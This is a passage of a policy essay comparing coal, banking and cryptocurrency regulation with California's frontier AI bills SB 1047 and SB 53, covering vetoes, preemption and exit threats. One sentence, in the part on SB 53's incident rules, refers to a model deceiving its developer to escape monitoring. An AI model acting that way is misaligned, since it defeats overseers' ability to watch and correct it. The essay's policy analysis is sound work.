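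Voters did not reward opposition to strip mining either. Jay Rockefeller ran for governor of West Virginia in 1972 on a promise to abolish it and lost. He won in 1976 after dropping the promise, and the next year he testified in favor of strip mining at a congressional hearing, according to a West Virginia University timeline. With coal paying wages in dozens of legislative districts, the legislature itself did most of the blocking that a governor's veto would otherwise have done.

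The federal minimum did not end this problem, because West Virginia took over enforcement in 1981. In 1999 a federal judge ruled that the state was illegally letting companies bury streams under waste from mountaintop mines. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2001, holding that private groups could not sue the state in federal court over a program that had become state law. Louise Dunlap, the lobbyist Carter thanked by name at the signing, said in West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *A 40-Year-Old Federal Law Literally Changed the Appalachian Landscape* that environmentalists were not celebrating the law's anniversary because of weak enforcement and budget cuts.

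### The scrubber bargain

Coal also contains sulfur, which burns to form sulfur dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs and causes acid rain. In 1971 the EPA limited new power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide for each million British thermal units (BTU) of heat. A utility could meet the limit by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from a plant's exhaust, or by buying low-sulfur coal. Much of that coal was in the West, so mines in places such as Ohio and Illinois stood to lose customers.

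According to *Beyond the New Deal* (1980), by the law professor Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, eastern coal producers then stopped trying to weaken pollution rules and instead backed a requirement that every new plant use a scrubber. A utility that had to pay for a scrubber anyway would have no reason to pay to ship coal from Wyoming. Environmental groups wanted scrubbers too, partly to protect clean air in the West and partly because utilities had been building taller smokestacks, which spread pollution instead of reducing it. According to an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, the United Mine Workers, whose members were concentrated in the East, and members of Congress from eastern coal states also backed the requirement.

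The utilities would have to pay for the scrubbers, but they were busy fighting other parts of the bill. The proposal first passed the House in 1976, when few members examined it. Carter signed the Clean Air Act amendments in August 1977. They required new plants to meet an emissions limit and also remove a percentage of their sulfur, but left the EPA to choose the percentage.

Until 1979, EPA staff argued over how to do that. Ackerman and Hassler reported that the agency's planners preferred to cut the limit to about 0.55 pounds and let utilities choose their own mix of cleaner coal and scrubbing. The final rule kept the 1.2-pound limit and required plants to remove 90 percent of the sulfur, or at least 70 percent if their emissions were very low. The table shows how much sulfur dioxide a plant would have to remove under each rule.

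| Sulfur dioxide from the untreated coal, per million BTU | 1971 rule | Planners' 0.55-pound limit | 1979 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 pounds (low-sulfur) | None | 54% | 70% |
| 6 pounds (high-sulfur) | 80% | 91% | 90% |

A plant burning low-sulfur coal needed no scrubber under the 1971 rule. The 1979 rule required scrubbers for both low- and high-sulfur coal, so low-sulfur coal lost much of its advantage. The planners' limit would have hurt the dirtiest coal most, because a scrubber that removes 90 percent of the sulfur can meet it only if the coal starts at 5.5 pounds or less.

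A working group from the EPA and other agencies concluded that a lower limit would not seriously harm coal producers, and a later modeling study reached the same conclusion. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the National Coal Association objected anyway. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, then the majority leader, joined the discussions, and eventually President Carter did too. Carter had wanted a stricter strip mining law in 1977, so even a president who favors regulation may pay attention to an industry's home states when a rule would send its customers elsewhere.

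The cost of this bargain to the public is disputed. Ackerman and Hassler thought it would waste tens of billions of dollars and leave some populous areas with worse air than if the EPA had done nothing. Smith and Randle, who had experience at the EPA, replied in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981) that most of this criticism applied to a stricter 1978 proposal, which would have cost $34 billion more than the final rule. They calculated that, compared with the 1971 rule, the final rule would reduce 1995 emissions by 14 percent nationally but by only 3 percent in the Midwest, where much of the acid rain originated. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1981 against utilities that found it too strict and environmental groups that found it too lax.

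Eastern producers won another protection in the 1977 amendments, which let the government require a utility to burn local coal if switching to coal from elsewhere would cause serious economic disruption. An out-of-state producer of low-sulfur coal challenged this provision and lost, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *McCoy Elkhorn Coal Corp. v. EPA* explains. These rules fit Stigler's account of regulation as protection against competitors, although the industry got them in a law that reduced pollution.

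### Aid for miners

The scrubber rule covered only new plants, and old ones kept producing acid rain. According to the Roanoke Times, Byrd resisted further sulfur controls for more than a decade. In 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, which received acid rain from Midwestern power plants, replaced him as majority leader. That year President George H. W. Bush proposed a clean air bill that would cover old plants.

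The EPA estimated that the bill could eliminate 15,000 jobs in high-sulfur coal mines by 2000. Byrd no longer expected to stop the bill, so he sought $700 million over four years for miners who lost their jobs, then $500 million over three. According to the Bangor Daily News, the money would have replaced part of their former pay and benefits and paid for retraining. Divided among 15,000 miners, $500 million would have been about $33,000 each, less than a year's average pay.

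On March 29, 1990, the Senate rejected the plan by 50 votes to 49 after Bush's staff and Senate leaders lobbied hard against it, the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Obstacle to Clean Air Bill Passage* (1990) reported. Joe Biden, then a senator from Delaware, had supported the plan but voted no. Before voting, he had left the floor to take a call from the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, who warned that Bush would veto the whole bill if the plan passed.

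The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that both of Virginia's senators also voted no. Virginia's coal was low in sulfur, and utilities were likely to buy more of it under the new law. The EIA's *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies* later found that utilities switching to low-sulfur coal expected to get two-thirds of it, about 24 million tons, from western Virginia, eastern Kentucky and southern West Virginia, so some mines in Byrd's own state also stood to gain.

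The Senate passed the clean air bill a few days later by 89 to 11. Only five Democrats voted no, all from West Virginia, Illinois or Ohio, which mined high-sulfur coal (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 55*). The final act included a smaller program for displaced workers, worth up to $250 million over five years.

### Sharing out the allowances

The act aimed to reduce acid rain mainly by limiting utilities' total sulfur dioxide emissions. The government gave utilities permits called allowances, each for one ton of emissions, which they could buy and sell. From 2000 it would issue only about 9 million a year. Because the total was fixed, Congress could give one utility more allowances without adding pollution or spending tax money, but only by giving others fewer.

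The result was a long list of special provisions. Power plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio received 200,000 extra allowances a year in the first phase, from 1995 to 1999. Congress set aside another 3.5 million for utilities that chose to install scrubbers, which preserved some demand for high-sulfur coal. At the mid-1990s price of roughly $100 each, those 3.5 million allowances were worth $350 million, though legislators in 1990 expected higher prices. The Senate had just refused to spend $500 million on miners, but it accepted an off-budget benefit of similar size for utilities.

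Congress never voted separately on the allocation of allowances. To test whether it could have won such a vote, Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, compared the allowances that utilities received with what simpler formulas would have given them. In their simulated votes, the actual allocation beat the plausible alternatives, which fits the idea that its drafters were building a majority.

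Joskow and Schmalensee found that the states that mined and burned high-sulfur coal failed to block the law and received fewer allowances than they would have under plausible alternatives. These states had little to bargain with because a bill that could pass with 89 votes did not need their support. The special provisions may have reduced their losses, but other states did better overall, so it does not follow that the provisions bought off the coal states.

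The fight over sulfur was partly misdirected, because eastern mines would have lost some customers even without an acid rain law. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes much of the program's low cost to the earlier deregulation of railroads, which made western coal cheaper to ship.

### What carries over to AI

Ford's vetoes support the prediction that executives hold back regulation, although he was a president worried about national energy supplies rather than a governor protecting local jobs. A president who believes that AI safety rules would help China could make a similar argument. Bush instead threatened a veto to stop the compensation while keeping the safety rule.

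West Virginia is evidence against the prediction that home-state legislatures will pass safety bills. California may still differ, because coal companies employed voters in many of West Virginia's districts, while frontier developers employ few voters anywhere. The prediction that places without the industry will go further is harder to test with coal, because Maine could not regulate a power plant in Ohio and needed Congress to do it, whereas a state can regulate AI models sold to its residents.

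Coal companies sued to get rid of a national standard rather than seek federal preemption of state rules, which were usually weaker than the federal ones. An industry's preference for federal or state power seems to depend on which government is more lenient at the time, and that is a better guide to AI developers' behavior than any general belief about federalism.

The evidence on what gets a stalled law passed is mixed. A new president did more than compensation to make the strip mining bill law, and the 1990 bill also had a new majority leader and a president who wanted it. A split in the industry did matter in 1977, but it led to a clean air rule that favored eastern coal. An AI safety rule could be similarly biased if developers helped write it. It might, for example, require a testing method that only the largest developers already used.

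The comparison is weakest on location. A mine cannot move, so a coal company could threaten to close but not to relocate. AI researchers can move, though many may not want to, and a developer can rent computing power in another state. But coal buyers could easily switch to a mine with weaker rules, because strip mining laws applied where companies dug the coal, not where they sold it. Developers cannot avoid SB 53 by working in another state. The argument Congress made in 1977 for a national minimum therefore applies more strongly to rules for data centers, which states compete to attract, than to a disclosure law for frontier models.

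## Finance: a home state that regulates and firms that can move

Finance is the closest parallel to frontier AI in California. Tobacco farms and coal mines could not leave their states, but a bank can move part of its business by leasing an office and hiring staff elsewhere. The securities industry is clustered in New York City and in good years has supplied around a fifth of New York State's tax revenue, yet the state polices it under a fraud law older than the federal securities laws. Some financial companies also carried out their threats to leave, so there is a record of what happened next.

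### The attorney general and Wall Street

New York's securities fraud law, the Martin Act, dates from 1921, and only the attorney general can enforce it, as Justice Ritter explained in a New York court opinion. The state's highest court held in *State v Rachmani Corp* (1988) that the attorney general does not have to allege that anyone meant to deceive investors, whereas most federal fraud suits require proof of intent or recklessness. In *Mens Rea and the Martin Act*, Izant describes a consensus that even a misdemeanor conviction requires no proof of intent, and considers this a major problem with the law.

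Eliot Spitzer, attorney general from 1999 to 2006, used this old law against the largest firms. In 2001 and early 2002, Congress and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were already looking into conflicts of interest among stock analysts. In April 2002 Spitzer announced a case against Merrill Lynch, based on internal emails that showed analysts under pressure to recommend the stocks of the firm's banking clients. The Alabama Securities Commission (2003) recounts that state, federal and industry regulators formed a joint task force soon afterwards. They announced an agreement in principle that December, in a joint statement published by the SEC (2002).

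Ten firms signed the final settlement in April 2003. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), they agreed to pay $1.3875 billion: $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in returned profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. They also had to separate their analysts from their investment bankers. The firms could afford the payments. Citigroup, which paid the largest share at $400 million, had earned about $15 billion in 2002.

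No legislature voted on the settlement, and no governor could veto it. The firms could not have avoided the case by moving, because the Martin Act covers securities sold in or from New York. Spitzer could still have brought a case against a Connecticut firm that sold shares to New Yorkers. But he could not have set national standards alone, because the SEC and the industry's own regulators also had authority over the firms and had to agree.

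Congress had tried to limit this kind of state power a few years earlier. After years of complaints from companies about meeting dozens of different standards, the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 stopped states from applying their own registration rules to mutual funds and to shares listed on the main exchanges. The act still let states sue for fraud, which allowed Spitzer's cases. In 2003 Representative Richard Baker of Louisiana proposed a bill to stop states from writing new conduct rules into settlements with brokerage firms. Spitzer and other state regulators campaigned against it, and it never became law.

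### How the card issuers left

In the 1970s most states capped interest on credit cards, usually at 18 percent a year. Minnesota's cap was 12 percent, but banks there could also charge an annual fee, and Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis charged $10. The First National Bank of Omaha, which was recruiting customers in Minnesota, followed Nebraska law and charged 18 percent on balances up to $999.99 and 12 percent above that, with no annual fee. Its card was cheaper than Marquette's only for people who owed less than about $167, the balance at which six extra points of interest cost $10 a year.

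Marquette sued. A federal law from 1864 allows a national bank (one with a federal charter) to charge the interest rate permitted in the state where it is "located". In *Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis v. First of Omaha Service Corp.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Omaha bank was located in Nebraska even when it lent to Minnesotans. The court acknowledged that this might make it harder for states to maintain interest caps, but said any correction would have to come from legislation.

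The historian Sean Vanatta, in *Citibank, Credit Cards, and the Local Politics of National Consumer Finance, 1968–1991* (2015), describes how the ruling became useful to Citibank, which had mailed cards to millions of people across the country. New York capped interest at 18 percent on the first $500 of a balance and 12 percent on the rest, and a judge had barred Citibank from charging fees to customers who paid in full each month. Visa's figures for June 1978 show how little room the caps left. For the average issuer, as a share of card balances,

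profit = 19% income − 7.7% processing − 1.7% fraud and bad debts − cost of borrowed money

so an issuer lost money once it paid more than 9.6 percent to borrow. Citibank's own cost was 9 percent that autumn, and it expected more than 10 percent a year later. After the Federal Reserve tightened policy in October 1979, interest rates rose far beyond that.

Democrats in the New York Assembly refused to lift the cap permanently, so Citibank looked for another home. Missouri was its obvious choice, but the state's bankers blocked it because they were still angry that Citibank had gone after their customers. South Dakota had just exempted regulated lenders from its cap, at the request of local bankers who did not know Citibank was interested. In March 1980 its legislature passed a second law inviting Citibank in, by a combined vote of 97 to 3. To protect local banks, the law limited each newcomer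 to a single office in a place unlikely to attract South Dakotans.

By the end of 1980 New York had raised its interest-rate ceiling to 25 percent. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Credit cards return, but at higher interest*, the banks got the increase only after threatening to move their credit operations elsewhere. Citibank left anyway, planning to move 2,000 jobs within four years. Chemical Bank said it had no immediate plans to move, and American Banker's *N.Y. tables interest-rate deregulation bill* later listed it among the banks with major card operations in New York. The higher ceiling may have kept Chemical in the state, but it might have stayed anyway.

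Chase asked Delaware for the deal Citibank had received, according to NerdWallet's *Why So Many Credit Cards Are From Delaware*. Delaware's 1981 law removed most interest caps and offered lower tax rates on larger profits, provided that a bank employed at least 100 people there within a year. By 1983, 44 states had loosened or abolished their caps, by Vanatta's count.

Delaware and South Dakota accounted for half the national growth in bank card loans from 1980 to 1987, according to the Chicago Fed's *Small States Teach a Big Banking Lesson* (1988). The paper warned other states that they would lose jobs if they did not compete, but its own figures for the Midwest support this less clearly.

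| State | Card interest cap | Growth in card loans, 1980–87 | Change in bank jobs, 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Removed in 1980 | 207,876% | +75% |
| Delaware | Mostly removed in 1981 | 24,375% | +347% |
| Illinois | Removed in 1981 | 36% | −1,998 jobs |
| Indiana | Raised to 21% in 1982 | 215% | +1.5% |
| Wisconsin | Kept at 18% | 106% | +4.6% |
| Michigan | Kept at 18% | 110% | −4.2% |
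| United States | | 243% | +7% |

Illinois removed its interest-rate cap and lost bank jobs, while Wisconsin kept its cap and gained them. The two pioneers won business from elsewhere, but states that merely copied them gained little. Winning the business also made the pioneers dependent on it. In 1991 South Dakota cut taxes on bank income above $500 million, a level only Citibank was approaching, because legislators feared that the bank might leave, though it had not threatened to.

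Citibank escaped the cap by moving its card unit, while keeping its headquarters in Manhattan and its customers in New York. Some states now want the rate to depend on the borrower's location instead. A federal law of 1980 gave state-chartered banks the same right to export interest rates, but let states opt out for loans made within their borders. Colorado opted out in 2023, and industry groups sued over which loans count as made in Colorado. An appeals panel sided with the state in November 2025, but the full court agreed to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks, Fintechs Get Full Appeals Court to Review Colorado Law* (2026). The judges were skeptical of Colorado's position at the August hearing, according to Berry's *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps* (2026).

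Industry groups sued Oregon over a similar law in June (Sanneh 2026, *Banks, fintechs sue Oregon over interest rate opt-out law*). In New York, State Senator Zellnor Myrie has proposed opting out too. His bill would treat a loan as made in New York if the borrower is a New York consumer and a material part of the transaction happens there (Myrie 2026, *Introducer's Memorandum in Support*). None of these laws would affect national banks, which keep the right that *Marquette* confirmed.

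### Federal preemption and the mortgage crisis

Around 2000, states began passing laws against predatory mortgages, which are loans made on abusive terms or to people who can't repay them. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters and supervises national banks, exempted those banks from state laws that "obstruct, impair or condition" their lending. According to the OCC's *Preemption Final Rule Questions and Answers* (2004), the exemption covered state rules on licensing, loan terms, disclosure and advertising. It also applied to the banks' subsidiaries.

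The agency argued that national banks needed one set of rules, and it adopted a national ban on consumer loans that relied on foreclosure for repayment. In the OCC (2004) announcement, Comptroller John Hawke said the agency had seen "only isolated cases" of abuse at national banks. The OCC also had an interest in the result, because its budget comes from fees on the banks it supervises.

A bank could therefore escape state lending laws without moving any staff. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC's American bank, both chartered by New York until then, switched to federal charters in 2004. Few other banks did the same. GAO found that less than 2 percent of banks switched between state and federal charters from 1990 to 2004, and that the effect of the OCC's rules on that choice was hard to isolate.

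The mortgage crisis that led to the 2008 House votes on foreclosure relief and the bank rescue also started a dispute over the OCC's rules. At a 2010 hearing, Phil Angelides, chair of the commission investigating the crisis, told the OCC that it had "tied the hands of the states" and then done nothing itself (Medill 2010). John Dugan, then comptroller, denied that preemption had caused the weak lending. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010), he blamed poor underwriting, especially by unregulated lenders and brokers.

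Dugan was probably right about who made most subprime loans, the risky mortgages at the center of the crisis, but wrong about the rule's effect. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) concluded that the rule increased risky lending and foreclosures. In states whose stricter laws had previously bound national banks, those banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007, according to the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group. Other lenders, including federal savings institutions with a similar exemption, still made about four-fifths of the subprime loans in those states. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015) used the rule as a natural experiment, comparing counties with many and few national banks in states with and without predatory lending laws. Lending grew faster, and the later bust was deeper, where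 the rule had more effect.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 narrowed the OCC's power to override state law. A state consumer finance law is now preempted only if it discriminates against national banks, conflicts with another federal law, or prevents or significantly interferes with a bank's exercise of its powers. The OCC must also examine state laws case by case. The act ended the exemption from state law for national banks' subsidiaries, which the Supreme Court had upheld in *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007). It also confirmed *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), which allows state attorneys general to sue national banks under state laws that still apply. That case grew out of an investigation that Spitzer began. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* (2018) reviews both cases. Dodd-Frank did not change banks' ability to export interest rates.

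Critics accuse the OCC of reviving the approach to preemption that Congress curtailed, and the question may return to the Supreme Court (Sanneh 2026, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*).

### New York's cryptocurrency license

In June 2015 New York's Department of Financial Services, where the state later chose to put its AI oversight, became the first state regulator to require a special license for cryptocurrency businesses. The license, nicknamed the BitLicense, required companies to hold enough capital, identify their customers, maintain a cybersecurity program and get approval for major new products. It applied to any company that stored or exchanged cryptocurrency for New Yorkers, wherever the company was based.

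At least ten companies stopped serving New Yorkers that summer. Among them were Kraken, an exchange then based in San Francisco, Bitfinex, run from Hong Kong, and ShapeShift, which objected to collecting its customers' personal details. Kraken said complying would cost more than the New York market was worth. In 2015 these companies were small and earned little in the state. A frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue would find New York's 20 million people harder to give up.

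Larger or better-funded companies stayed. Circle received the first license in September 2015, and Coinbase, which kept operating while its application was pending, got one in 2017. Gemini and Paxos, both based in New York City, obtained state trust company charters. So the best-known companies that left were based elsewhere and gave up their New York customers, while the main local companies accepted regulation. The state made entry easier in 2020 with a conditional license, which PayPal was the first to receive, but Kraken still did not serve New Yorkers in 2025.

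Leaving New York did not always end a company's dealings with the state. The attorney general investigated Bitfinex under the Martin Act, alleging that it had kept trading with New Yorkers. A state appeals court let the investigation continue in 2020, and the next year Bitfinex and an affiliate paid $18.5 million and agreed to stay out of New York.

Few states copied the license, and most relied on their existing rules for money transfer companies. Louisiana passed a licensing law in 2020. California's legislature passed one in 2022, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, citing its cost to the state and the possibility of federal rules. Two months later the exchange FTX collapsed and left customers short of billions of dollars. FTX had never received a New York license, so New Yorkers could not open accounts on its American exchange. Newsom signed a similar bill in October 2023.

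Wyoming, by contrast, created a special bank charter for cryptocurrency companies in 2019. Kraken received the first one in 2020 and moved its headquarters to Wyoming in 2025. The move did not exempt it from New York's license requirement.

### Which rules a move could escape

| Rule | What it depended on | How a company could escape |
|---|---|---|
| New York's cap on card interest | Where the bank was located | Move the card unit and keep the customers |
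| State mortgage lending laws, 2004–2010 | Whether the lender had a federal charter | Change charter without moving |
| Martin Act | Dealing in securities in or from New York | Stop doing that business |
| Cryptocurrency license | Serving New Yorkers | Give up New York customers |

SB 53 most resembles the cryptocurrency license, because whether it applies depends on where a developer sells. California could lose that advantage without any company moving if Congress created a federal license that exempted AI developers from state law, as the OCC's rule exempted national banks.

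### Judging the predictions

Finance contradicts the prediction that states without an industry will regulate it more strictly. South Dakota and Delaware had almost no credit card business. South Dakota lifted its interest-rate cap to help local lenders and soon afterward passed a law to bring in Citibank, and Delaware removed most of its caps to attract other banks. Wyoming did much the same to attract cryptocurrency firms. These states had reason to be lenient because a charter or an office would bring them jobs and taxes, while most of the borrowers lived elsewhere. States such as Colorado and Oregon now want to cap the rates of out-of-state lenders to protect their own borrowers.

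The evidence for the prediction about home-state legislatures is weak. Assembly Democrats in New York defended the interest cap while it was costing Citibank a lot of money, but they lost within months once the bank could move elsewhere. The state's toughest actions since then did not need a legislative vote, because Spitzer used a 1921 law and a state agency wrote the cryptocurrency license.

Executive officials have a mixed record on regulating home industries. An elected attorney general and a department under the governor regulated New York's, while Governor Newsom blocked a bill affecting one of California's home industries. The OCC limited state regulation more than any governor did, by displacing laws that state legislatures had already passed.

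The prediction that an industry will seek preemption fits best. Securities firms obtained it from Congress in 1996, and national banks obtained it from their own regulator in 2004 without a vote in Congress. AI developers have no such regulator.

Scandals and losses came before the 2003 settlement, Dodd-Frank and California's cryptocurrency law. The California law is the best test of their effect, because the same governor considered similar bills before and after the losses, but Newsom had also had another year to see whether Congress would act. Dodd-Frank depended on large Democratic majorities as well as the crisis. Compensation also helped pass a law in South Dakota, where local banks supported letting Citibank in, in return for protection, but that law weakened consumer protection in other states.

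## California's bills from 2024 to 2026

California's record with frontier developers is much shorter than New York's with banks, but its bills are easier to compare because one governor decided on all of them. Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict frontier safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. In 2026 he signed two laws on outside checks and asked how the state could revive much of what he had vetoed. His party controlled the legislature throughout, so the differences in his decisions must come from the bills themselves, events, or changes in his own position.

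### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on extra data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

Before training a model, a developer had to put protections against theft in place, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. It did not include copies that other people had downloaded, an important limit for companies that publish their models. No state official could order a shutdown, though the attorney general could ask a court for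 an injunction.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a largely unsupervised model, as well as other harms of similar severity. If the risk was "unreasonable", the developer could not release the model. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could compare its precautions with those of rivals with similarly powerful models, so a company that fell behind its competitors on safety would have been easier to sue.

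From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to cut off their access.

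The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A California bill needs a majority of all members, so the 16 Assembly members who did not vote had the same effect as opponents. The Senate's 30 votes would have been enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's 48 were six short.

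Most of the elected Democrats who opposed the bill had no vote on it. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the U.S. House wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it reached him in its existing form. They warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Three of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represented Silicon Valley, and the others came from Sacramento, San Diego and the Los Angeles area. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, came out against the bill the next day. Wiener also represented San Francisco, so the industry's location did not determine which side a politician took. It may have affected where opponents applied pressure, because an industry with few legislators of its own could not expect to win a floor vote in Sacramento but needed only the governor to veto the bill.

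### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His veto message is mostly about the bill's design (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

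Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues, so a small company with a dangerous model has fewer duties under it than it might have had under SB 1047. SB 53's duties also don't depend on whether a model is used in a hospital or a video game. SB 1047 partly addressed his complaint that the law must adapt. It required a state agency to update the computing thresholds every year by regulation, subject to approval by a new nine-member board, and the governor would have appointed five of the members. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends changes, which the legislature must then pass.

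Newsom could defend accepting a size threshold in one bill and rejecting it in the other, because a badly drawn threshold does more damage in a law that can keep a product off the market than in one that requires companies to publish documents. He doesn't make this argument in his veto message. If this was his reasoning, his real objection was to the strictness of the duties.

Before making these criticisms, Newsom wrote that "California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies". He credited the lead to the state's universities, workforce and intellectual freedom, and said he took seriously "the responsibility to regulate this industry". Read literally, this makes the lead a reason to regulate. He did not write that companies might leave, and he gave no figures for jobs or tax revenue. The closest he came was to warn that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels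 advancement in favor of the public good".

The message is therefore weak evidence for the prediction that home-state executives act as brakes, since Newsom cited the industry's presence without saying that the bill endangered it. He had been more direct twelve days earlier at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco, where he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", especially on developers who share their models openly. This worry was about what companies would build, and only indirectly about where.

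He also rejected the argument that a state has no role in regulating a national security risk. A "California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed this input during the legislative process, "when there was time to make changes to the bill". In Peltzman's model, an official under pressure from both sides usually settles on a weaker rule, as New York's governors do through chapter amendments. A weaker version of the California bill came the following year, but if Wiener's account is right, Newsom could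 have asked for one while the legislature was still in session, instead of letting the bill reach his desk and vetoing it.

### SB 53 beside SB 1047

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of academics and policy experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The California Governor's Office (2025) repeated the figure of 32 companies in its announcement of the report. The legislature passed SB 53 that September and cited the group's "sound principles" in the bill's findings.

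Wiener wrote both bills, and they define size the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) shows how much he gave up.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop every copy it controls | No duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report |
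| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Other remedies for the attorney general | Court orders, damages and punitive damages | None listed |
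| Companies that rent out computing power | Must identify customers training large models | No duty |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |

SB 53 kept mainly the disclosure measures from SB 1047. It requires a published safety plan and incident reports, and it protects some whistleblowers. Both bills also called for plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. SB 53 added a requirement that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, normally every three months. It is also stricter about paperwork, since a company can be penalized for failing to publish a document even if nobody is harmed.

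The least visible change is a narrower definition of a reportable incident. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the controls around it. Under SB 53, developers mostly have to report an event only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophe has happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which must be reported only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

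Some of the weakening happened while SB 53 was moving through the legislature. The bill had passed an Assembly committee by 10 to 0 before its sponsors amended it to address opponents' concerns (California State Assembly, 2025). Winshell (2025) attributes the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. The strict and mild bills received nearly the same support in the Senate, with 30 votes for the strict one and 29 for the mild one. That suggests senators' support depended more on party and on Wiener than on how much the bill would cost developers. If so, the real bargaining was over what the governor would sign.

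Whether SB 53 was a good trade depends on what disclosure can achieve. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench the wrong policy, while a late one may leave people unprotected. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets the government check it. But SB 53 left most of the verification system unbuilt. The report notes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

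### OpenAI's threat and its promise

While the legislature was finishing SB 53, OpenAI was negotiating with the state over its plan to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. A nonprofit controlled the business, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if regulators blocked the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, which summarized the report, put the funding at stake at $19 billion. OpenAI responded that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

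This is the best-documented exit threat by a frontier developer, and it concerned charity supervision, not a safety bill. Moving might have helped in this case, because a state's power to supervise a charity depends partly on where the charity operates and keeps its assets. SB 53, by contrast, applies to models offered in California wherever the company is based. But the attorney general's authority extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, so moving would not have fully freed the company from state oversight.

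In the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California, and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had personally assured Bonta that the company would stay and expand, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The promise to stay, which followed a threat to leave, helped OpenAI win Bonta's agreement.

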